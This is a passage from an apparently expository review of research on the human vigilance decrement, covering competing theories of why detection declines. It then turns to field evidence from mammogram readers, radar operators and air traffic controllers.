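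The curve-fitting experiments have not used a display in continuous motion either. In the 1960s, the continuous clock produced the most consistent losses of sensitivity. The argument about rare false alarms does not account for these losses, because Mackworth and Taylor's watchers made a substantial number of false alarms in most conditions. Lapses or tired eyes might still explain the losses.

For these reasons Klein and Feltmate argued in 2025 that rejecting the idea of sensitivity loss altogether is "certainly unwarranted", though they accept that rare false alarms, lapses and guesses can all make sensitivity seem to fall when it has not. They note that Thomson and colleagues limited their title to "modern" vigilance tasks, apparently meaning short ones. They want researchers to repeat the kind of classification that Parasuraman and See carried out, using methods that avoid these artefacts.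 The 356-person experiment, published after their review, does this for one kind of task. Until someone does it for long watches and moving displays, a supervisor of such a watch cannot assume that asking watchers to report doubtful cases will recover most of the missed signals.

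## What causes the decline, and what slows it?

In the best recent experiments, watchers become stricter about what they report and have more lapses of attention, but these measurements don't show why. Some researchers think that watching uses up a mental capacity that only rest restores. Others think the capacity remains but people gradually direct it elsewhere, such as to their own thoughts. Learning may also contribute, because watchers who discover that signals are rare have good reason to report fewer.

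### Learning that signals are rare

In the 1950s James Deese proposed that watchers keep a running average of what has happened and use it to predict what will come next. Many people begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get. As the minutes pass without one, they lower their estimate and demand more evidence before they report anything.

Craig later made this idea more exact by linking it to probability matching. Trained observers who know how often signals come tend to make about as many reports as there are signals. Someone who expects too many signals therefore makes too many reports at first, then cuts back until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals.

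Suppose that one event in 50 is a signal and that a watcher has a constant d′ of 2. If the watcher starts with a criterion of 0.75, 1,000 events produce about 12 hits and 39 false alarms, or 51 reports for 20 signals. To make only 20 reports, the watcher has to raise the criterion to 1.25, and 1,000 events then produce 8 hits and 12 false alarms. The hit rate has fallen from 60 to 40 percent, although the watcher is neither tired nor bored and can tell signals from harmless events as well as before.

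According to Klein and Feltmate, Craig's analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported the idea that people's criterion becomes stricter partly because they overestimate at first how often signals will occur. Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiments also support this idea. They varied the share of disc displays that contained a signal from 2 to 36 percent, and people made more hits and more false alarms when signals were common. The criterion became stricter during the session, more so when signals were rare. On a watch with few signals, people who had practised with frequent signals declined more steeply than people who had practised with a realistic number.

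Expectancy cannot be the whole explanation. A half-hour break restored Mackworth's watchers to their starting level, though they are unlikely to have forgotten in that time how rare the double jumps were. A belief that signals are rare also doesn't explain why people have more lapses of attention as a session goes on.

### Running out of attention

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews gave a well-known defence of the resource-depletion account in 2008. They argued that watching for rare signals is hard and stressful mental work, contrary to the common view that it is dull but easy. On this account, people have a limited supply of attention, and judging one event after another drains it faster than it can refill. As the supply shrinks, they miss more signals.

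If depletion causes the decline, harder tasks should produce steeper declines, and rest should reverse them. Extra effort could raise performance throughout the watch but could not prevent the decline, because the supply would still be running down. This last prediction most clearly distinguishes depletion from other explanations.

Some good evidence supports the account. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) lists several experiments in which more demanding tasks produced larger decrements, and others in which sleep loss worsened the decrement. People also tend to report feeling tired and stressed after a long watch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had too little to do.

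Holding something in memory should use up more of the supply, and a few studies have found that it steepens the decline, but other results fit less well. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 adults who judged pairs of lines. In one session, they decided whether the two lines were the same length. In another, they decided whether both lines were longer or shorter than a remembered standard. The researchers had matched the two tasks for difficulty and expected more false alarms in the memory task, but people made more in the other one. Overall accuracy slipped from 91 to 89 percent after the first quarter of the trials, with no reliable difference between the tasks. The researchers' computer simulations suggest that remembering the standard helped people prepare for each pair and hold back wrong responses.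 If so, a memory requirement may make a task more demanding and also keep people engaged with it.

Another objection, which Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) raise in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, is that a gradual loss of resources does not explain why performance drops so early or why a short break can restore it so quickly. A defender can reply that resources refill quickly, but then needs some way to measure them apart from performance. Otherwise, depletion and refilling could be used to explain any decline or recovery.

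One proposal is that the resource is the brain's energy supply. Active nerve cells use glucose, and neighbouring support cells called astrocytes store a reserve of it as glycogen. Hemmerich and colleagues explain that the brain might draw on that reserve when a task is worth the energy, which would account for short bursts of recovery. This could also explain why low blood sugar has not always harmed sustained attention in experiments. But nobody has shown that running down these stores causes the vigilance decrement.

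### Too little to do

Other researchers think the problem is that a watch demands too little. In 1997, Ian Robertson and colleagues introduced the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), in which participants see a stream of single digits and press a key for every digit except one, often a 3. Most people soon press almost automatically, and press for some of the 3s as well. According to Klein and Feltmate, the original study found that people who made more mistakes on the test also had more everyday lapses, such as forgetting why they had gone into a room, by their own account or a relative's. Patients with brain injuries made more mistakes than healthy people, and those with more severe injuries tended to make more.

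Robertson's mindlessness theory is that a monotonous task gives the mind too little support, so people withdraw their attention and respond by habit. This suggests that more varied or engaging tasks should help, and some experiments have found that they do. But *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that the theory explains why attention leaves the task but not why people start thinking about something else.

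Mind-wandering theories fill this gap by proposing that attention turns inward, to plans, memories and worries. Researchers usually test them by stopping people at unpredictable moments and asking what they were thinking about. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, did this 15 times during a ten-minute online SART taken by 310 students. Between the first and last thirds of the task, the accuracy score fell by about 7 percent, and the average rating of mind wandering rose from 1.4 to 1.8 on a scale from 1 ("completely on-task") to 5 ("completely off-task"). Students whose mind wandering rose faster tended to lose accuracy faster, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two rates. An earlier study of military personnel had found a strong link between mind wandering and accuracy on a 20-minute version of the task.

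This does not show that wandering thoughts caused the mistakes. Losing interest may lead to both mind-wandering and careless responses, and someone who has just noticed a mistake may be more likely to report having drifted off. The SART is also an odd model of a watch, because its participants press a key for about 95 percent of the events, while a radar operator responds to hardly any. A typical mistake on the SART is therefore a wrong key press, not a missed signal, and may come from working too fast. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2024 study by Bedi, Russell and Helton, which concluded that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the SART to be a good vigilance task.

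People's minds seem to wander most when a task needs little deliberate control. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering* compared the SART with a simpler task in which people just responded quickly to every stimulus. Their minds wandered more during the simpler task, and in both tasks this happened more often by accident than on purpose. Boredom is a good explanation for this, but it does not explain why performance can also decline steeply when signals are hard to distinguish.

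Some researchers therefore look for a level of demand between too little and too much. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study in which performance fell under low and high mental load but held up under a moderate load. A later attempt did not reproduce the result.

### Turning attention to something else

In 2015, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek tried to reconcile the two sides with the resource-control account. They proposed that the total amount of attention stays constant during a watch, but that the mind wanders by default, so people need executive control, the deliberate direction of thought and action, to keep their attention on the task. As this control weakens, more of that attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Unlike mindlessness theory, their account explains why performance can suffer on a difficult task, which leaves less attention to spare when thoughts stray.

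The central claim that control weakens has only modest support. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found a fairly small correlation between people's decline in detecting signals and a decline in their cognitive control. Another study found no decline in control. Descriptions of the mechanism also differ. Sharpe and Tyndall write that control becomes fatigued, which would make this another depletion account. Hemmerich and colleagues write that people adopt less effortful strategies as they adjust to the low chance of a signal, which is closer to an expectancy account.

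In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed an explanation for why people relax control. Doing one task means giving up the chance to do others, and they argued that the mind keeps comparing the value of the current task with that of the alternatives, though not necessarily consciously. The value of staying with a task usually falls over time, while the alternatives become more attractive. People feel this change as boredom or effort, and eventually put less into the task. The account was about mental effort in general, but it applies easily to a watch, where nothing happens most of the time.

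If this opportunity-cost account is right, how hard people work should depend on what else they could be doing. *Inattention over time-on-task* (Drody, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Tam and Inzlicht that tested this with videos. People found a single video more boring if they had first been free to switch between several than if they watched the single video first. The single video was no harder to follow, but people who had already had a choice were aware of the alternatives.

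Drody and colleagues also describe studies of students' off-task activity that are hard to explain by depletion. During a three-hour lecture, students used their laptops for unrelated things most often near the beginning and middle, and less towards the end. In a 15-minute study session, time spent on other activities also fell steeply near the end. If the students had been running out of attention, they should have been most distracted then. But they had less to gain by turning to something else when they could see the end coming.

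Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the decrement comes largely from requiring people to keep a watch that someone else has set. Hemmerich and colleagues agree that motivation matters but reject the suggestion that the decline occurs mainly in the laboratory, citing declines among drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance. Letting people control the pace of the task helps, which is at least consistent with Hancock's argument.

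### Do breaks restore attention or renew interest?

Mackworth found that rest works well, but nearly every account of the decline can explain why. A break might restore depleted mental resources, relieve boredom or bring wandering attention back to the job. Interrupting the watch with another task is a better test, because more work should not help much if people need rest.

In 2011, Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras tested whether interruptions could prevent the decline. They suspected that people grow used to a goal they hold continuously, much as they stop noticing a constant sound, and that briefly setting the goal aside would refresh it. Their participants watched for rare visual signals while remembering a few digits. Performance fell steeply among those who had to recall the digits only at the end, but not among those who were also asked about them now and then during the watch.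 Because the interruptions added work, this was evidence against the idea that the decline comes simply from a lack of rest.

William Helton and Paul Russell, who favour the depletion account, challenged that conclusion. In their experiments, complete rest restored performance best, and breaks spent on other tasks helped less. Changing tasks may still have some benefit, because an interruption may revive interest even if it demands effort, but these results make it hard to treat a change of goal as a full substitute for rest.

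The length of the break may matter too. Interruptions of 30 seconds helped in the early experiment with a clock and flashing lights, but much shorter pauses do not reliably prevent the decline. Matthew Robison and colleagues gave participants ten seconds off after every block of about a minute and a half, and performance still declined among those who received no information during the pause. The task was difficult, so ten-second pauses may still help with easier ones.

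### Rewards and interest

The depletion theory and its rivals differ more clearly in what they predict about motivation. If people run out of attention, a reward might make them work harder from the start, but it should not make the decline less steep, and might make it steeper because they would use up their supply faster. If people instead choose how much attention to give, a reason to care should help them keep going.

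Drody and colleagues tested this by showing students a new letter every two and a half seconds and asking them to press a key when it matched the one before. The students could play an unrelated video on the same screen at any time. The experimenters told one group that they could leave an hour-long session early, with full credit, if they did well enough, but everyone actually did the task for 20 minutes.

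Among 157 students in a laboratory, the share of matches detected fell more slowly in the group hoping to leave early. That group's video watching also increased more slowly. An online replication produced the same pattern. Its two groups reported similar motivation when they began the letter task, but motivation then fell more slowly in the group with something to gain.

The promise of an early finish slowed the decline but did not stop it. The effect on the rate of decline was small, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation that remained after the experimenters allowed for other differences. In the online study, the researchers excluded a third of the 428 participants, mostly because they performed too poorly to show that they were following the instructions. False alarms were so rare in both studies that researchers cannot tell whether the promise affected sensitivity, lapses or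 the criterion.

A defender of depletion could also argue that tired people turn to the video because watching it is easier than comparing letters. That would explain the rise in video watching, but not why an early finish should slow the decline. To explain that, the defender would have to add that people keep some attention in reserve and use it only when the reward is good enough. The theory would then also depend on people's judgement of whether the task is worth the effort.

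Other experiments have found that the benefits of rewards can be brief. In the study by Schwartzman and colleagues, students who said they were more motivated or interested showed smaller increases in mind wandering and in the variability of their response times, but their accuracy did not decline any more slowly. They gave their ratings after the task, so some may have reported more interest because it had gone well. The researchers did not try to raise anyone's interest, and the more interested students may have differed in other ways. The study therefore supports a link between interest and steady attention, but it cannot show that making a watch more interesting would prevent missed signals.

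### Feedback

Feedback offers a similar test, because telling people how they are doing does not obviously give them more attention. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, by Robison, Flores and Rudd, reports three experiments. A letter D, a backward D or a zero flashed for 40 milliseconds against a patterned background, and students had to press a key for each zero, which made up one symbol in six. After each block of 90 symbols, one group saw an accuracy score (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate), while the other saw only a message that the block had ended. Both groups had the same ten-second pause.

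The first experiment tested 595 students for nine minutes. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity as calculated by the usual formula fell by 0.60 standardised units (0.60 times the spread of individual changes) in the group without feedback and hardly changed in the group with feedback. Part of this difference arose because the feedback group improved after seeing their first score. Their sensitivity then declined from the second block to the fifth, though by less than in the other group.

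In the second experiment, 99 students did the task for 18 minutes. The decline was 1.09 standardised units without feedback and 0.40 with it. The fitted trends imply that hit rates dropped by about 23 percentage points without feedback and 7 with it. If depletion were the only cause, we would expect roughly parallel declines, with the feedback group perhaps doing better throughout.

But when the researchers repeated the 18-minute task with 281 students at the University of Notre Dame, feedback did not help. Students' performance declined whether they received feedback throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. The researchers had planned to test whether any benefit would last after feedback stopped, which might have shown whether feedback works by motivating people or by helping them judge their own performance. Because they found no benefit, they could not tell which.

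To explain the difference, Robison and colleagues looked at reasoning tests the students had taken as part of larger studies. Notre Dame students scored higher, and across the samples feedback helped lower scorers most. The researchers suggested that people with stronger reasoning skills may already keep track of their own mistakes. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results, and the students also attended different universities and took the vigilance test in different settings. The explanation also doesn't account for why the stronger students, who supposedly monitor themselves well, declined anyway.

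It is also unclear from older research how feedback works. People sometimes do better with false feedback, so feedback may not need to be accurate. Asking people to rate their own performance can also reduce the decline, which suggests that self-checking helps. Feedback may change expectations too, since cautious watchers who see a score of 60 percent can infer that they are probably missing signals and should report more doubtful ones. In the first two experiments, people who received feedback shifted their criterion for reporting a signal less.

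Training with feedback can have a lasting benefit, but it does not remove the decrement. Robison and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers who practised finding roadside bombs with feedback did better on a later test without it, though their performance still declined during that test. On a real watch, as on the wartime patrols, feedback may be impossible because nobody knows the correct answer. Airports get around this by adding computer-generated images of weapons to some X-ray pictures of real bags.

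### Why d′ fell in one experiment and not another

Robison and colleagues found a large fall in d′, but in the same year McCarley and colleagues found no loss of sensitivity in their psychometric curves. Lapses may account for part of the disagreement. Robison and colleagues used zeros that all had the same strength, so they could not separate lapses from failures to make out the symbol. Feedback might have helped by preventing lapses without improving perception.

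The shortage of false alarms, which Thomson and colleagues had warned about, may account for more of the decline. When a student made no false alarms in a block, the researchers entered a rate of 1 percent, so growing caution could have looked like a loss of sensitivity here too.

These problems probably do not explain everything. Across the two groups in the 18-minute experiment, false alarms rose slightly while hits fell, a pattern that a stricter criterion alone cannot produce. Careless key presses might produce it, and so might a real loss of sensitivity in a task that showed each symbol only briefly. False alarms did not rise reliably in the other two experiments. The tasks also differed, since McCarley's participants judged the distance between marks instead of identifying symbols. An experiment could test the disagreement by showing zeros of varying clarity, with and without feedback,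 and fitting a psychometric curve to each group.

### Spiders, rats and dolphins

Research on animals can also test these explanations, because some that suit people are less convincing for a spider. *Vigilance all the way down* reported two experiments in which jumping spiders, which hunt by sight, detected fewer signals over time. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the spiders' curve next to one from people, and the two are very similar.

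The second spider experiment tested whether the spiders stopped responding simply because their sense organs had adapted to the repeated stimulus. A later study found a smaller decline in spiders given caffeine, which suggests that the brain is involved too. Other researchers found a decrement in two-year-old rats, and reversed it with nicotine, amphetamine or caffeine. These results are a problem for any theory that the decline requires daydreaming about one's plans and worries. They are compatible with depletion, and also with a tendency to stop making an effort when a task brings little reward. The stimulant results do not favor either explanation, because the drugs might increase the supply of attention or make an animal more willing to use it.

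Dolphins can keep watch for much longer. They sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and they need to surface to breathe even while resting. *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days without Interruption* (Branstetter, Finneran and colleagues, 2012) describes earlier sessions of 120 continuous hours in which dolphins listened to half-second tones and reported the occasional tone that lasted a second and a half. The animals performed well throughout.

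Branstetter and colleagues asked two dolphins to search for artificial echoes at eight points around a floating pen in San Diego Bay. Each echo became available at an unpredictable time and remained so for two minutes. A dolphin that reported an echo by pressing a paddle heard a tone and received fish. Over three five-day sessions, the female detected between 96 and almost 100 percent of the targets and the male between 75 and 86 percent. Misses increased over the days of each session, but total misses fell from one session to the next. The female later worked for 15 days with no significant decline, until a winter storm ended the test.

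Dolphins may still have a vigilance decrement despite these results. Two animals are too few to represent a species, and the researchers chose the female for the longest test because she performed better. A two-minute echo also gave a dolphin that had stopped paying attention plenty of time to start again. The 120-hour listening sessions are better evidence that the animals stayed alert, because the tones lasted only half a second or one and a half seconds. Both dolphins in the echo experiment also received immediate feedback and food for correct reports, which can slow the decline in people.

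The results do show that a very long watch need not end in failure. In dolphins, sleeping with half the brain may prevent the loss of alertness that builds up in other animals over several days. Half-brain sleep would not explain why people decline within 15 minutes, long before they need to sleep. Branstetter and colleagues also compared whole days, so a dip in the first half hour would have been hard to see.

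### Why researchers expect several causes

The simplest depletion account fits this evidence worst. A shrinking supply of attention does not easily explain why a promise or an accuracy score slowed the decline, or why students returned to their work near the end of a lecture. The results fit better with accounts in which people turn part of their attention elsewhere, and opportunity cost gives the clearest reason for doing so. Depletion may still play a part, because rest restores performance better than another task does, some demanding tasks produce steeper declines, and even people with a reason to do well get worse.

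A fully attentive person can still reject a doubtful signal after learning that signals are rare. Expectancy explains this, but the attention accounts do not. The stricter criterion and the lapses may therefore have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help the other.

Sharpe and Tyndall conclude that perfect vigilance is impossible because attention pulses several times a second and brain networks fluctuate even in people with excellent concentration. These fluctuations may explain why people miss some signals at any time, but because they are present from the start of a watch, they do not by themselves explain why people miss more signals as it goes on.

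Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains the decrement and that researchers should build models that combine attention, motivation, mind wandering and the limits of the brain. They are not neutral, because Smilek helped develop the resource-control account and worked on the video experiments, both of which count against depletion. But Klein and Feltmate, who approach the subject through its history, also think that several causes often operate together, in proportions that vary from one watch to another. Broadbent had reached a similar view by 1971.

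*Hybrid framework of fatigue* (2024) is an attempt to make such a combination precise. It joins two older ideas. One is that people balance the wish to do well against the wish to be comfortable, and decide whether to try harder when their performance slips. The other is that attention breaks off in microlapses, which last fractions of a second and become more common with time. An earlier computer model based on microlapses reproduced a rise in very slow responses, from 1 percent early in a simple reaction task to more than 5 percent at the end.

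The researchers added a measure of motivated effort, taken from fast electrical activity over the front of the brain, and simulated people's performance on a short watch. The combined models fit the data at least as well as the microlapse model. However, the brain activity did not correlate with the slowing of people's responses, so it cannot yet be used to judge how badly a particular watcher is doing. The framework also deals mainly with effort and lapses, so to explain why attentive watchers reject doubtful signals, a modeller would probably have to add what watchers learn about how rare the signals are.

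## Do professionals decline at work as people do in the laboratory?

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory volunteers who knew that a missed signal would hurt nobody. Radiologists and radar operators have years of practice and strong reasons to stay alert, but researchers have seldom measured how well they do over a working session, because real targets are so rare that a study needs an enormous number of cases. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline. Only four had looked for it in people doing their ordinary jobs: two of radar operators, one of airport baggage screeners and one of Norwegian radiologists. Their own study, of breast screening in England, was the fifth.

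### Two hundred mammograms in a row

In England two specialists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied a year of records from 46 screening centres, covering 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. The year began in 2012, before AI began to read mammograms alongside radiologists. Software had recorded the time of each decision, so the researchers could count how many women a reader had assessed since the last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without a decision.

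Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, or about 8 in every 1,000. Doctors diagnosed another 2,046 who developed symptoms within three years, so the researchers could also count cancers the readers had not caught.

Mackworth's watchers missed more signals as their watch went on, but the readers showed no significant change over 200 consecutive women, either in the number of cancers they detected or in the share of all cancers they caught. Their recall rate fell from 4.66 percent at the start of a run to 3.99 percent at the 40th woman and 3.24 percent at the 200th. They also worked faster, with the average time per woman falling from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates amounts to 28,400 women, nearly all of them healthy.

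Breaks partly reversed these changes. Readers initially recalled about 5 percent of women for further tests after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7 percent after any break of 20 minutes or more. Mackworth's watchers also returned to their starting level after a rest, which he counted as a recovery. In breast screening, the return toward the starting level meant that readers recalled more healthy women.

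These patterns were caused by how far the readers had got through the list, not by differences between the women. The records came from a trial, and in one arm of it the two readers went through each list in opposite directions, so the first woman for one reader was the last for the other. If the patterns had arisen because women with more suspicious images tended to come early in the list, one reader's recall rate would have fallen during the session and the other's would have risen. Both fell, and both readers sped up. This check covers single lists, which typically held about 35 women, and the researchers plotted the results only to the 60th woman, so it provides little evidence about the later part of a run of 200.

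The trial was originally meant to counteract the vigilance decrement. If both readers become less vigilant towards the end of a list, reversing the order for one of them means they are least vigilant for different women, so each should catch some of the cancers the other misses. Reversing the order did not increase the number of cancers found.

Readers also chose how long to work, and those who preferred long runs might simply have been quick readers who recalled few women. The researchers repeated the analysis using only runs of at least a given length, and recalls declined in the same way each time. But this does not account for readers who stopped because they felt tired, since someone who took a break after 80 women never contributed a tired 150th reading. The results therefore apply to people who are free to stop, and would not justify requiring anyone to read 200 sets of images without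 a break. The researchers recommend letting readers choose the length of their sessions.

The finding that detection held up is also less certain than it sounds. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further women in a run (margin of error 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, the central estimate is a fall in the odds of roughly 8 percent, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3 percent. Detection clearly did not collapse, but readers may have missed somewhat more cancers towards the end of a run.

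### A small fall in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, did find a decline. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists of images from 610,104 women screened between 2012 and 2018. Two radiologists each score the images from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a joint discussion, which decides whether to recall the woman. A false positive in this study therefore often means a needless discussion rather than a needless recall.

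Between the 10th and 200th woman in a batch, the cancers that radiologists flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, and false positives fell from 54 to 39. The median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th woman to 23 seconds at the 150th.

The table gives the hit and false-alarm rates that Backmann and colleagues estimated for four positions in a batch. The values of d′ and c follow from these rates by the signal detection formulas given earlier.

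| Position in the batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Sensitivity (d′) hardly changes, while the criterion (c) rises steadily. If d′ had stayed at 2.83 and only c had risen, from 0.21 to 0.46, the hit rate would have fallen to 83.0 percent and the false-alarm rate to 3.0 percent, very close to the observed rates. The stricter criterion therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall in both rates.

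The radiologists' hit rate fell by more percentage points than their false-alarm rate, but the false alarms they avoided far outnumbered the additional cancers they missed. This is because only about five women in every 1,000 had cancer, and any of the other 995 could have had a false alarm.

The Norwegian figures have weaknesses that the English ones do not. Backmann and colleagues could count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so the hit rates and d′ in the table are too high. Radiologists detected cancer nearly twice as often in the first three women in a batch as in later ones, apparently because staff sometimes told them about suspicious images, which they then read first. The researchers left those three positions out of their estimates, but any cases staff had pointed out that were read fourth or fifth would still make the early readings look better. The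 researchers also had no reversed lists to check whether the women at different positions in a batch differed.

### One shift, two results

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found the same pattern in England, where the criterion rose without a matching change in d′. They suggest that the shift led to more missed cancers in Norway than in England because the two programmes were at different points on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. The curve is steep where readers flag very little and nearly flat where they flag a great deal. Readers on the flat part can become stricter and miss almost no additional cancers, since the cases they stop flagging are the least suspicious. The same reduction in false alarms loses more hits on the steep part.

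The explanation works only if the Norwegian readers were stricter, and another comparison gives little support for that. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* compares individual readers in England, Norway and Sweden. The Norwegian readers had the highest false-positive rate, at 5.1 percent, and the English readers had the highest hit rate, at 78.2 percent.

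The English and Norwegian results may differ little. Suppose that an English reader catches 78 percent of cancers at the start of a run. About 0.8 percentage points of the recall rate are women who have cancer, so false recalls fell from roughly 3.9 to 2.5 percent over 200 women. If d′ did not change, the criterion must have risen by 0.2, slightly more than it rose in Norway between the 10th and 200th woman. That would lower the hit rate to about 72 percent, so the reader would miss 8 percent of the cancers they would otherwise have caught, which is also the central estimate from the English records. The Norwegian loss over nearly the same number of women was 10 percent. On these figures, readers in both countries became stricter to a similar degree, and the English loss was too small for the researchers to distinguish from chance.

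Faster reading may be part of the same change. In Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert's multiple-decision model of visual search, one threshold sets how suspicious a spot must look before the searcher reports it, and another sets how long the searcher looks before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that both thresholds also move during a session. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for 17 percent of the fall in detected cancers. This effect may be small because experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second whether a mammogram is abnormal, and use that impression to decide where to look.

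So these professionals changed in one of the ways that laboratory watchers do. Whether this is a decline depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Mackworth's watchers gained nothing by making fewer false reports, but an unnecessary recall frightens a healthy woman and takes up a clinic's time. The second reader can also catch some of the cancers that a stricter first reader misses.

### Radiologists under test conditions

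Radiologists have performed more like laboratory watchers when researchers gave them sets of images to read as a test. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six such studies, tracking performance through each session. Between 41 and 76 percent of the cases were abnormal, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening. The table gives the change from the beginning to the end of a session, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

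| Images read in one session | Change in hit rate | Change in correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 27 women's mammograms | +15* | +8* |
| 50 women's mammograms | −7 | +7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | +27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | +5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | +3 |

Readers correctly rejected more of the normal cases in every set, though the increase was not always reliable, and they sped up by 9 to 23 percent in all the sets with recorded times. These results fit a rising criterion better than the idea that people become stricter as they learn how rare signals are, because radiologists used to seeing few abnormalities had good reason to report more of them in a set where half the cases were abnormal.

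The CT readers showed by far the largest decline. In the last quarter of the session, they rated 41 percent of the scans with lung nodules as certainly clear, against 10 percent in the first quarter. Correct rejections rose by only three points, so a stricter criterion can explain the loss only if the readers made very few false alarms from the start. This was also the set in which the experimenters controlled the pace. They scrolled through each scan at a fixed speed, so a reader whose attention lapsed for a moment could not go back.

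None of the six studies was designed to measure change over a session. In all but the bone study, experimenters used only a few different orders of cases, so some sets may have become harder towards the end. The readers also knew that no patient depended on them. Earlier comparisons cited in the 2024 paper found that radiologists' scores on test sets poorly predict their performance in the clinic.

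Professionals may decline when reading longer, more complicated images, even when they set their own pace. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI* covers mammogram readers in England's health service who learned to read a shortened form of breast MRI. In larger batches, up to 50 scans, they tended to clear more healthy cases correctly but detect fewer cancers. Beyond 50 scans, their overall agreement with the true outcome tended to worsen. For mammograms, Backmann and colleagues tentatively suggested 60 to 70 readings as a good batch size. Both limits are far below the 200 that the English screening study would allow, and neither comes from an experiment that assigned readers to batches of different sizes.

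### Radar rooms and control towers

The field studies of radar operators seem to disagree. A 1944 RAF report, *Changes in efficiency during ASV watches*, found that performance dropped after about 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and after about 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft. The report is brief, gives few details of its methods and omits the number of operators. Nobody on a patrol knew which submarines an operator had missed, so it is hard to tell what the RAF measured.

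Half a century later, Pigeau and colleagues (1995) avoided that problem in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*. Operators in North Bay, Ontario, identified all aircraft entering Canadian airspace for NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada. The researchers mixed simulated aircraft, which looked exactly like real ones, into the live traffic on the operators' own consoles. Because they knew when each simulated aircraft had appeared, they could time how long the operator took to notice it.

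According to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), the 16 experienced operators became slower as a watch went on only on the night shift, with one size of sector, and for aircraft that were not broadcasting a transponder signal. Detecting those aircraft was a successive discrimination in Parasuraman's terms, because operators had to compare them with a remembered standard. Pigeau and colleagues concluded that a decrement can occur in a real job but is weaker than in laboratory studies.

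Taylor-Phillips and colleagues overstate the case by listing this study as one that found no decrement. The two radar studies differ mainly in how widespread the decline was. Because only the night shift was studied, it is unclear how much of the slowing came from time on watch and how much from the time of night.

Air traffic controllers watch similar screens but also talk to pilots, plan routes and hand aircraft over to colleagues. Canadian researchers examined 265 operating errors by controllers and found that about 40 percent occurred in the first half hour at a position, 70 percent in the first hour and 85 percent in the first 90 minutes. If errors were spread evenly over two-hour spells, the figures would be 25, 50 and 75 percent. The early errors might come from controllers who had not yet formed a mental picture of the traffic, though the researchers found no direct support for this.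 Some of the clustering may also arise because many spells end before the second hour, so controllers spend more time in the early minutes than in the later ones.

The National Research Council found no evidence of a significant decline in vigilance within the two-hour limit that American air traffic controllers worked under. The newer *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* tested working controllers across day and night shifts and concluded that time on task and the hour of the night both affect their vigilance. Some were already impaired before the shift began, apparently from accumulated sleep loss. They protected their accuracy by responding more slowly.

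### Did the laboratory create the decrement?

The decline tends to be smaller in larger, cleaner field studies. Hancock (2013) offers one possible explanation in *In Search of Vigilance*, where he compares the decrement to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment. He regards the fall in detections as a sensible adjustment to bad conditions, and wants designers to remove the need for enforced watches and stop blaming the watcher.

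Brief signals are the feature of the laboratory task most likely to matter. On Mackworth's clock, the signal was a double jump of the hand that was over within a second. *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, notes that the wartime decline was greatest when signals were short, rare, faint and simple, and studies reviewed by the National Academies Press found that detection improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a reader whose attention lapses for ten seconds can still find the cancer afterwards. Lapses could therefore become more common during a session without causing the reader to miss more cancers.

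Pace also matters. In most experiments a new event arrives every second or two, whether or not the watcher is ready. People can rest briefly between events that come at regular intervals, and the National Academies Press describes experiments in which performance worsened when irregular timing prevented this. Mammogram readers can slow down, look again or take a break. The baggage screeners in the fourth field study also had some control over their pace. They chose when to take breaks and did no worse than colleagues on the usual 20-minute sessions.

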